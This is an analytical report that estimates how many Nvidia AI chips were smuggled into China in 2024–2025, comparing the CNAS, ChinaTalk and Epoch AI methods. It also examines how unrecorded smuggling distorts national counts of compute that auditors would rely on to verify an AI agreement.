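Even a careful census will show where Megaspeed's chips are at the end of 2026, not where they were in 2025. Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant since the first visits, so many of the servers may have moved. A server could have spent a year in China and come back, though it's hard to see why anyone would take that risk. More realistically, Megaspeed may have lawfully sold some of its hardware since then, and an auditor would have to trace any such sales before concluding that a missing server was smuggled.

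Public evidence available in December 2026 supports only a rough estimate that Megaspeed has 86,000 to 136,000 chips in Southeast Asia, with the upper figure 58% higher than the lower one. The range is this wide even though Megaspeed should be easier to count than most owners of AI chips. It is one company, it made most of its purchases within six weeks in 2025, and customs records list it as the importer. Nvidia also visited its sites within months and gave the results to the US government, although Nvidia had an interest in finding nothing wrong. The true number could fall outside the range, because the customs data may be incomplete and two of the operators disputed Nvidia's account.

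The American inquiry began about two years ago, and nearly a year has passed since Bloomberg reported the gap. Governments may have better numbers they haven't released, particularly if Nvidia's answer to the May 2025 request included serial numbers. An auditor who could obtain that answer, the server makers' delivery lists and the dated results of each site visit might settle much of the question in a few weeks. Without those records, counting the chips gets harder as servers move, leases end and the people who arranged the shipments stay out of reach.

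## How many chips have been smuggled

Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips are only one case. To estimate all smuggling into China, researchers have to collect such cases, decide how much of each to believe, and guess how much smuggling nobody has noticed. CNAS published an estimate in June 2025. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* followed in spring 2026, and Epoch AI published its own estimate on 29 April 2026. All three estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

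Epoch AI compared the three sets of results. The researchers are 90% confident that each true figure lies within the range in brackets.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
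| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100e, total | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

### The CNAS estimate for 2024

In October 2023, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a report by the think tank IAPS, judged that smuggling was happening "to a limited extent". That same month, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that a concerted effort would have an even chance of bringing in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later CNAS paper gave a median estimate of about 140,000 for that year, eleven times as high.

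Most of the new evidence came from journalists. In one case, which The Information reported and CNAS retells, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented data-centre space to satisfy any Nvidia inspectors. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

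Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes for CNAS. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in various countries. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, order large quantities of chips directly from server makers or chipmakers, and send some of them to China. The inputs include the number of sellers, how many chips each sells a year, the number of fronts and the size of their orders. Grunewald and Fist ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. They combined the two routes, giving more weight to the one they thought more likely. The top of the resulting range is about 45 times the bottom.

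CNAS also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 chips, which matches CNAS's figure of around 100,000 for December 2024. But the averages come from only some of the sellers on one site, and the others may not have had as much stock. Some listings may also be fake, and two sellers may have advertised the same chips. CNAS treats the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, and they are too unreliable to support more than that.

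### ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025

Epoch AI dates the ChinaTalk article to April 2025, which must be a mistake. The article covers smuggling during all of 2025 and discusses the Super Micro charges, which became public on 19 March 2026. ChinaTalk must have published it between that date and Epoch AI's report in late April.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, ran a simulation similar to CNAS's and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) smuggled in 2025. His median was 240,000 before the Super Micro news, so that single case raised it by 30%.

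Zakaria's total of 452,000 H100e includes CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, with each chip counted as one H100e. Epoch AI thinks CNAS's figure includes many older A100s and converts it to 103,000 H100e, which would lower Zakaria's total to about 415,000. For the total's 90% range, Zakaria added the low ends for the two years to get 193,500 and the high ends to get 1.345 million. This gives a true 90% range only if the two years' errors are perfectly correlated. If they are partly independent, the range should be narrower.

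ChinaTalk also reports that a colleague, Nick Corvino, estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its AI models. His estimate was roughly 2.8 million H100e, the same as Zakaria's total for smuggled, legally imported, Chinese-made and rented chips combined. This is a useful check on the total but not much of a check on the smuggling estimate, which makes up only 16% of it. Even if the smuggling estimate were cut to zero or doubled, the total would still be well inside Zakaria's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

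### Epoch AI's list of cases

Epoch AI used two methods. The first, which it calls diversion, starts with a list of publicly reported cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 | Indictment; one guilty plea |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Press reports; no charges |
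| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Fraud charges in Singapore |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | Fraud charges in Singapore |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 | Press reports |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 | Press reports |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 | Press reports |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 | US criminal charges |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | Indictment |
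| Two small sellers | 66 | 21 | Press reports |
| Epoch AI's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

Many of these chip counts are converted from dollar amounts. The entries for Aperia and Li Ming, for instance, both work out to exactly $25,000 a chip, and their combined value matches the $390 million in transactions that Singapore prosecutors described in March 2025. The ALX figure of 1,600 may be a misreading. The affidavit in that case describes purchases of over 200 H100s, and 1,600 is the number of chips in 200 eight-chip servers.

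These smaller entries barely affect the total, because Super Micro and Megaspeed make up 89% of it. Those two companies' H100e figures depend heavily on which chip models were involved. Epoch AI assumes that half of the Super Micro chips and 80% of the missing Megaspeed chips were B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. If the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed were all H100s or H200s, that entry would fall from 111,000 to 50,000 H100e.

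### From the list to a total

Epoch AI first discounts the cases it is less sure of. It assumes that 50% to 100% of the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers reached China (midpoint 75%), as did 0% to 100% of Megaspeed's missing chips (midpoint 50%). It then reduces the total for all cases to account for inaccurate reporting, using a median accuracy of 80%, and divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks has become public, using a median of about 25%.

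Using round numbers, the calculation is:

141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's own median for this method is 530,000. The results differ somewhat because the simulation draws each input from a range, and the median of its results needn't match a single calculation using the middle value of each input.

The same calculation gives 1.5 million H100e with a detection rate of 10% and 191,000 with a rate of 80%. Epoch AI's range for the diversion method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone could produce nearly all of that range. Epoch AI gives the 90% range for the detection rate as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote. A rate of 60% would give 255,000 H100e.

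The next table shows how much the two large cases matter. The second row assumes that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China. The third counts only the $510 million in Super Micro servers that the indictment specifically places in China.

| Assumption about the cases | 10% detected | 25% detected | 80% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's midpoints | 1,530,000 | 612,000 | 191,000 |
| No Megaspeed chips in China | 1,086,000 | 434,000 | 136,000 |
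| Only $510 million from Super Micro | 914,000 | 366,000 | 114,000 |
| Both changes | 470,000 | 188,000 | 59,000 |

Evidence published since April supports a high share for Super Micro. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OBON, a Bangkok company, received at least about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. They would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. OBON could hardly have run most of them there unnoticed, though this doesn't prove they went to China.

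The evidence on Megaspeed is less clear. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. If he is right, the second row of the table applies. Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in the warehouses it visited later, so Epoch AI's 50% still seems a reasonable guess.

### Where the 25% comes from

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its median estimate partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers these closer comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smugglers leave financial records. Once investigators catch a repeat offender, they can use those records to find earlier shipments they missed.

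That argument is plausible, but a fraud detection rate usually describes the share of offenders or schemes that investigators find, whereas Epoch AI needs the share of chips. Large schemes are probably easier to find because they involve more people, money and electricity. Suppose one scheme moves 100,000 chips and thirty others move 2,000 each, for a total of 160,000. If investigators find the large scheme and three small ones, they have found 13% of the schemes but 66% of the chips. Dividing the 106,000 known chips by 13% would give over 800,000, about five times the true number.

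If this is how chip smuggling works, 25% is too low and Epoch AI's total is too high. Dividing the Super Micro and Megaspeed entries by 25% also implies that for every chip in these two huge cases, three more went to China through unreported schemes, which could be many small ones or a few more very large ones.

Other considerations suggest the opposite. Tax authorities have auditors and legal access to bank records, and they can check a random sample of taxpayers to see how much they normally miss. BIS has only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to CNAS, and Chinese law and a US–China agreement reportedly limit its investigations inside China. Investigators also had little time to find the shipments of late 2025 before Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, and the known prosecutions took more than a year to become public.

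A rate anywhere from 15% to 60% seems defensible. With Epoch AI's other midpoints, that gives between 255,000 and about 1 million H100e.

### Counting sellers in China

Epoch AI's second method looks at the resale of smuggled chips in China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so sellers can advertise and reporters can interview them. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) features middlemen and independent shops that repair banned chips or salvage their parts. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One seller told the newspaper that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

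Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges, about 75 dealers and 1,565 chips, give 117,000 chips. Some buyers import chips without using a dealer, so Epoch AI divides by the share it thinks passes through dealers, about 82%, to get a total of 143,000 smuggled chips.

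This estimate nearly matches CNAS's 140,000, mainly because Epoch AI took both ranges from CNAS. It also depends heavily on the largest sellers. If sales follow the usual skewed distribution for such a range, a few big dealers raise the average to about 2,700 chips per seller. Using that average instead of the midpoint gives a total of nearly 250,000.

The simulation also requires an assumption about how closely sellers' volumes move together. Epoch AI combined a shared market-wide change with separate variation for each seller. The range would be unrealistically wide if every seller's volume rose and fell by the same amount, and too narrow if each varied independently, because high and low sales would cancel out.

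Adding up dealers' sales can count the same chip more than once, because when one dealer buys from another, both may truthfully report selling it. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings in which a subsidiary of an online liquor seller sold banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, which rented them to the AI developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot disputes the filings. If chips commonly change hands twice inside China, this method could produce double the true total.

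Some chips may also leave China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026, identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. Their sales offers don't confirm that any chips were delivered, but a count based on dealers' sales would still include any such chips in China's stock.

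The best evidence on the market's size in 2025 comes from the Financial Times. It found that $1 billion of chips reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. At that rate, 96,000 chips would reach China in a year, about a third of Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 for 2025. The newspaper presumably missed many sales, but smugglers should have been busy in those months because Chinese companies had just lost access to the H20. Either the reporters saw only about a third of the market or Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is too high.

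Prices might help show how many chips were smuggled, since plentiful smuggled chips should sell for little more than legal ones. CNAS concluded from press reports that smuggled chips in 2024 were not substantially more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks rather than months. But the $120 million order for 2,400 H100s comes to $50,000 a chip, twice the server maker's price that Epoch AI uses. The order may have included networking equipment, and the broker's margin is unknown. Epoch AI thinks resale prices may be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would fit a tighter market than CNAS describes.

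### Combining the two methods

The resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines this estimate with the diversion estimate by averaging random draws from the two, giving more weight to the latter. The combined median is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Averaging narrows the range because a very high draw from one method is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. The top of the combined range is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with about nine times for diversion and ten times for resale. Averaging also raises the median, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A simple average of the two medians would be 615,000, and the extra weight on diversion should lower it, but the long upper tails raise the combined median to 660,000.

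This narrowing would be justified if the two methods had independent errors, but they share some of their evidence. Five sellers appear in both lists, though they account for only about 9,000 H100e. Super Micro servers may be a bigger overlap. The Financial Times repeatedly mentioned them in its report on the Chinese market, and some could be the same servers as in the indictment. Epoch AI doesn't count these chips twice, because it averages the two totals instead of adding them, but an exaggerated case may still raise both estimates.

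A more cautious approach would treat the two methods as competing answers and draw each sample from one or the other. With equal weights, the 90% range would run from about 200,000 to about 2 million, but the median would stay near 600,000.

The similarity of the three published estimates isn't strong confirmation, because CNAS's assumptions about a few dozen sellers affect all of them. ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for sellers and sales. Zakaria, Grunewald and Fist also gave Epoch AI feedback on its work. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the organisation added the smuggling estimates to its public data on chip ownership on 30 April, so researchers who use those data as a separate source will rely on the same assumptions.

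### A check from trade data

Trade statistics provide a way to check smuggling estimates without assuming a detection rate or counting dealers. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

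Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap if exporters hid the servers from Malaysian customs and importers declared them openly in China, where they had little reason to lie. At $25,000 to $45,000 a chip, $3.2 billion would buy 71,000 to 128,000 chips. That is roughly 130,000 H100 equivalents if they were all H100s, or 180,000 if they were all B200s.

The gap could have other causes. China may attribute servers to Malaysia because a factory there made them, even if they arrived through another country. Ordinary servers could also account for part of the money. But the comparison misses chips that took other routes and chips that importers declared as something else. If even half of the gap represents smuggled AI chips, this one route would account for at least 64,000 H100e. Adding the Super Micro servers, which allegedly went to a company in Thailand, would make a total below 100,000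 H100e hard to believe.

### Nvidia's case that smuggling is small

For years, Nvidia has disputed the importance of smuggling. In May 2025 it dismissed as "tall tales" the idea that people could smuggle "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in fake baby bumps or alongside live lobsters, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). Huang said the same month that there was no evidence of diversion.

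Servers are impractical to hide in luggage because of their size, but the Houston defendants used pallets and air freight. For that kind of smuggling, false paperwork matters much more than the weight of the goods.

Huang changed his position at a House hearing on 1 December 2026, when he acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. He also testified that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Huang had dropped his argument that smuggling was "fake news", and Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness". According to Gioino's *Troubling and potentially telling* (2026), Huang's defence is that Nvidia didn't know, and a Republican senator is demanding Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told the company.

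Huang's admission shows that smuggling happened but gives little indication of how much. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That could be true of Nvidia's sales even if Epoch AI's estimate is right, because the median estimate of smuggled computing capacity is only about 3% of the world's AI total, though roughly a third of China's.

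The sceptics' better argument is that there is little proof. Hsu is the only defendant who has admitted to a quantity in Epoch AI's list, and that guilty plea covers 1,776 chips, about 0.3% of the 660,000. Sun's plea in the Super Micro case doesn't establish how many servers went to China. Most of the brokers in the press reports are anonymous and may have exaggerated their business to impress customers or reporters.

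CNAS replies that detailed evidence would be scarce even if smuggling were widespread. American exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so they have little reason to investigate what happens to chips after a sale. BIS has few staff, and private researchers can't inspect Chinese data centres. These obstacles explain why the evidence is thin, but they are no basis for estimating how much smuggling has gone undetected.

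Epoch AI's diversion method gives a total below 100,000 H100e only if one assumes that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China, that only $510 million worth of the Super Micro servers did, and that reporters and investigators have already found almost half of all smuggling. Each assumption is possible, but all three together seem unlikely, particularly given the trade data. A total of 200,000 or 300,000 H100e is much easier to defend.

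Jeffrey Kessler's July 2026 testimony about "minimal exports" concerned licensed H200 sales, so it isn't evidence that smuggling was small. If anything, slow legal deliveries gave Chinese buyers a reason to keep seeking chips from other sources.

### What has emerged since April 2026

None of the three estimates covers 2026. Smuggling attempts have continued, though the public evidence is too scattered to show how many succeed. Malaysian officials intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At the average price in the Super Micro case, that would be about 50 servers, or 400 chips. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 banned B300s, which would fill four servers, through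 monitoring systems linked to China Telecom's network.

Epoch AI's 2025 figure of 480,000 H100e would be a poor estimate for 2026. The arrests may have closed some large smuggling channels, while newer chips give each smuggled server more computing capacity. Epoch AI declined to predict whether smuggling would grow.

The most important new claim is that Alice Huang helped arrange earlier shipments, worth at least $7.5 billion, that moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The Information reported this, citing two people who know her. Grunewald, who relays the report, says it is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. No court has tested the claim, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the claim is accurate, Huang helped move about half as many chips as Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 for all smugglers through 2025.

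Later discoveries like this can help test the detection rate. If only a quarter of the smuggling up to 2025 was public in April 2026, much more should still become public. The criminal cases announced since then have added little. Earthmade's alleged exports in 2023 and 2024 total around 10,000 chips, and the Keelung case involves 592. But the Alice Huang claim could more than double the number of chips in Epoch AI's list, depending on how many of those chips are already on it.

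Adding those 240,000 chips to the list and dividing by 25% again would be a mistake, because Epoch AI's total already includes a large allowance for undiscovered smuggling, and a newly discovered case may be part of it. If it is, the detection rate would have to rise along with the list, and the total might hardly change.

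## How smuggling distorts a national count, and how fast

An auditor counting China's AI chips would have to add Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025, to the chips China bought legally and made itself, then subtract those that have left the country or stopped working. The smuggling figure is small relative to the world's stock but large relative to China's. Its effect on later counts depends mostly on how much smuggling continued after 2025.

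### The sum

A country's chip stock on a given date is:

stock = recorded arrivals + domestic production − recorded departures − retirements + unrecorded arrivals − unrecorded departures

Customs entries, invoices, factory logs and asset registers provide data for the first four terms, though records of retirements are poor everywhere. The last two terms cover smuggling. Counting only from records in effect sets both to zero, which gives a minimum for a country that receives smuggled chips. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures for China's AI computing as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the data are opaque.

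Every unrecorded departure from one country is an unrecorded arrival in another, so the errors in national counts cancel worldwide and the total from production data stays correct. The overcount appears in the last country where records place the chips, which may be the transit country or the supposed buyer's country.

The errors in the two countries' counts stop cancelling out when a diverted chip stops working. If a smuggled chip burns out in Shenzhen, China's real stock falls by one and the error in China's count disappears. But the chip stays in Malaysia's records, because nobody there has the machine or a reason to write it off. Malaysia's count is still one too high, so the world total is now one too high as well.

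### China's total at the end of 2025

Epoch AI says the known smuggling cases, which add up to 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), equal roughly a quarter of the computing capacity China bought legally or made itself. That implies about 1.13 million H100e from those two sources. Epoch AI also puts the median smuggling estimate at about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world stock of around 22 million H100e.

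| Smuggling estimate | Smuggled (million H100e) | China's total (million H100e) | Smuggled share of China's total | Smuggled share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.29 | 1.42 | 20% | 1% |
| Median | 0.66 | 1.79 | 37% | 3% |
| High | 1.6 | 2.73 | 59% | 7% |

China therefore had between 26% and 142% more computing capacity than the legal and domestic figures show. The same chips add very little to the world total.

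The 1.13 million figure is approximate. If "roughly a quarter" means anything from 22% to 28%, it could be between 1.0 and 1.3 million. ChinaTalk counted model by model and got 460,000 H100e of legal imports and 904,000 of domestic production, for a total of 1.36 million. Adding Epoch AI's smuggling range raises that total to between 1.65 and 2.96 million.

Most of the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's 1.36 million comes from China's own factories, whose output it puts at between 560,000 and 1.1 million H100e, a range of 540,000 compared with 1.3 million for smuggling. Even a complete list of smuggled chips would leave a large gap in the count unless Chinese chipmakers disclosed their output.

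Estimates that don't use shipment records can't yet narrow the range. Nick Corvino's demand-based calculation for ChinaTalk starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100e and reaches 2.8 million by assuming that Chinese companies use only 20% of their capacity at any time. Assuming 40% instead would give 1.4 million. Both totals include chips rented abroad, so neither counts only the chips inside China.

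An official Chinese figure has a similar problem. According to a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article, a government speech put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 supplies about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit, so the total could be equivalent to 1.6 million H100s or 0.8 million. It's unclear from the comment which precision the officials used, or whether their total includes smuggled chips.

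Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database, launched in October 2026, that uses customs and production records to estimate where chips have gone since 2022. It puts 72% of computing capacity in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes. The range in the table above corresponds to 6% to 12% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which is compatible with the database's figure for China, although the database covers a slightly different period. Adding a smuggling estimate to that figure could count some servers twice, because Chinese importers may have declared smuggled servers openly, as the mismatch with Malaysia's export data suggests.

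The database can also be used to roughly estimate the error in transit countries. The United States and China together account for 82%, and all other countries account for the remaining 18%, or about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. If records wrongly placed all 660,000 smuggled H100e in those other countries, their combined total would be 20% too high. At the top of Epoch AI's range, it would be 68% too high. The error for a single country such as Malaysia could be much larger, since diverted chips passed through only a few places.

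The size of the distortion also depends on what the chips are used for. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 (range 1% to 40%) and 6% of the capacity it acquired for inference, or running finished models (range 1% to 30%). The H20s that China bought legally that year were weak at arithmetic but had plenty of memory, which suits inference. A count in H100e gives the H20s little weight, so it overstates smuggling's share of inference capacity.

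### How fast the error grew in 2025

At the end of 2024, Epoch AI's range for smuggled capacity was 64,000 to 419,000 H100e, a spread of 355,000. A year later the spread was 1.3 million, nearly four times as wide. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the world's stock of chips tripled over the same year, so the spread grew somewhat faster than the stock.

The median estimate of AI compute smuggled into China in 2025 is 480,000 H100e, or 40,000 a month (range 16,000 to 107,000 a month). For each month that governments put off a baseline inventory that year, China's unrecorded stock probably grew by about that monthly amount.

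No comparable estimate exists for 2026, but smuggling attempts continued. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reported in June that officers had found 72 servers declared as "computer components" and bound for another Asian destination. A customs official said the shipper had listed Malaysia as a transit point to get around restrictions. The $12.2 million seizure described earlier, which Fortune reported in October, followed the same pattern.

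If the 72 servers each held eight chips, the June seizure involved 576 chips. At Epoch AI's median rate for 2025, smugglers moved that many in about 18 hours. The seizure shows that smugglers were still using the route, but it is consistent with almost any level of traffic.

### Three years of growth

How much smuggling distorts a later count depends on what smugglers did after 2025. The following projection is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the stock of 1.13 million H100e that China bought legally or made doubles every year, reaching 9 million at the end of 2028. Over the same period, smuggling could stop, continue at the 2025 rate, or grow so that the smuggled stock also doubles every year.

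| Smuggling after 2025 | China's total, low (million H100e) | China's total, high (million H100e) | High ÷ low | Difference (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, for comparison | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Stops | 9.3 | 10.6 | 1.14 | 1.3 |
| Continues at the 2025 rate | 9.9 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Smuggled stock doubles yearly | 11.4 | 21.8 | 1.9 | 10.5 |

The low column uses the bottom of Epoch AI's range for every year, and the high column uses the top. This is reasonable because the main unknown, the share of smuggling that goes undetected, would probably bias every year's estimate in the same direction.

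If smuggling stopped at the end of 2025, the old error would become a small percentage of a much larger stock. An auditor in 2028 could know China's total to within about 14% without finding any smuggled chips. But 1.3 million H100e would still be in doubt, and whether 14% is good enough depends on how large a hidden stock would be tolerable under an agreement.

If smuggling kept pace, the ratio would stay the same while the number of chips in doubt grew eightfold. The upper end of that scenario is hard to believe, because smugglers would have to bring in another 11 million H100e in three years. That would cost about $200 billion at the late-2025 price of Blackwell chips, roughly $18,000 per H100e. Newer chips will provide more computing capacity per dollar, but moving even half that much money through shell companies would be difficult to hide.

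The middle row seems the most useful for planning. Smuggling rose from 2024 to 2025 partly because export controls became stricter, according to Epoch AI, and the arrests since then are unlikely to have stopped it.

### Is doubling realistic?

Doubling is too low a growth rate for the world as a whole. The computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, after growing about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The world's stock tripled to 22 million H100e in 2025, so it gained about 15 million that year. If yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold, the stock will reach about 380 million at the end of 2028, 17 times as many as three years earlier.

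China can't grow at that rate from its own factories. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a forecast that Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Even if Nvidia made every AI chip in the world, those percentages would limit Huawei's output to at most 1.5 million H100e in 2026 and about 2.3 million in 2028. Assuming 2% for 2027, the three-year total would be 5.6 million.

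Huawei accounted for about 78% of domestic capacity in ChinaTalk's count. If other Chinese chipmakers keep their share, domestic production would add up to 7.2 million H100e, and China's stock without smuggling or further legal imports would reach 8.3 million. That is close to the 9 million that three years of doubling would give.

It is also an upper bound, because Nvidia has large competitors. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips alone reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia supplied two-thirds of the world's new capacity, the same calculation would put China's stock at about 5.9 million H100e. The error from past smuggling would then shrink more slowly. With no smuggling after 2025, the high total would be 1.21 times the low one, rather than 1.14 times. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate, the high total would be about 1.7 times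 the low one.

Smugglers don't face the limits that hold back Chinese factories, because they draw on Nvidia's output, which is growing much faster. If they kept diverting the same fraction of the world's chips, smuggled capacity would reach 5 to 28 million H100e by the end of 2028. Added to the 8.3 million from other sources, this would make the high total 2.7 times the low one, so the count would become less certain even in percentage terms. The upper end would cost over $450 billion at 2025 prices and is even less believable than the top of the table. But a much smaller increase in smuggling could outpace domestic production.

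Retirements reduce the error, but not by much in three years. If smuggling stopped in 2025 and 10% of the smuggled chips failed or went out of use each year, the number of chips in doubt would fall from 1.3 million H100e to just under 1 million, and the high total would be 1.10 times the low one. At 20% a year, the ratio would be 1.07.

Smuggled chips may well fail faster than others. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia wouldn't service them, and that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. ChinaTalk's count doesn't subtract burnt-out chips. That omission hardly matters for China's older legal imports, because those chips are slow. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought almost 198,000 A100s before the 2022 controls, but they amount to only 62,000 H100 equivalents. Even if all of them had stopped working, its figure for legal imports and domestic production would be less than 5% too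 high.

As the old chips become a smaller part of the stock, the quality of new records matters more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says newly made chips take more than a year to make up most of the stock. At the growth rates above, chips that existed at the end of 2025 would be about 6% of the world's capacity three years later, even if all of them still worked.

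### What legal sales would change

Licensed chips add to China's stock without adding to the error in the count, but few have arrived. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China between December 2025, when the United States agreed to allow sales, and November 2026. That equals one month of smuggling at Epoch AI's median rate for 2025.

The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could have a much larger effect. If all of them crossed the border with proper paperwork, the recorded part of the end-2025 total would rise from 1.13 to 1.73 million H100e. The high estimate of China's stock would then be 1.65 times the low one instead of 1.9 times, though the difference between them would still be 1.3 million H100e.

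The number of those chips is also nearly as large as the median estimate of the number smuggled, so an agreement would have to specify whether Hong Kong counts as part of China. Otherwise, two auditors with identical records could reach totals that differ by 600,000 H100e.

Legal sales reduce the absolute error only when they replace smuggling. If licensed chips halved smuggling from 2026 on, the error in the middle scenario would be about 3.0 million H100e in 2028 instead of 4.6 million. Some evidence suggests that legal sales can replace smuggling. Epoch AI says demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted its H20 restriction, though it may have recovered after Beijing restricted imports.

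The H200 is a better substitute than the H20 for smuggled H100s, but not for Blackwells, which were the most sought-after smuggled chips in mid-2025. So few H200s reached the mainland in 2026 that they probably displaced little smuggling that year. A steady supply of licensed chips might displace more, if Chinese regulators let companies use them.

If a Chinese company imports a chip under licence and then resells it to a Chinese military laboratory, the sale may break the licence conditions, but it doesn't change China's chip total.

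### How the evidence disappears

An auditor can in principle correct old errors by tracing individual sales, but this gets harder every year. The US Export Administration Regulations require companies to keep records for five years after an export, or after any later re-export or diversion they know about. A diversion that nobody has noticed doesn't extend the deadline. From August 2028, companies can therefore legally discard records of exports from August 2023, when ALX Solutions allegedly began buying H100s. They can start discarding records from spring 2025 in 2030.

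Once BIS or another agency has requested a record, a company can't destroy it without that agency's written permission, so documents from the known prosecutions should survive. The rule offers less protection for records in cases that investigators haven't found, and it may not cover a seller that thought its customer was American and never exported anything.

Five years is only a minimum, and Nvidia and the big server makers have commercial reasons to keep serial numbers for longer, such as warranty claims and repairs. Shell buyers, such as the Malaysian company created for the 2,400-chip order, have no such reasons. Once a company like that closes, its email account lapses and nobody may be left to answer a request for documents. Records from the middle of the chain, where the diversion took place, are therefore the most likely to be lost.

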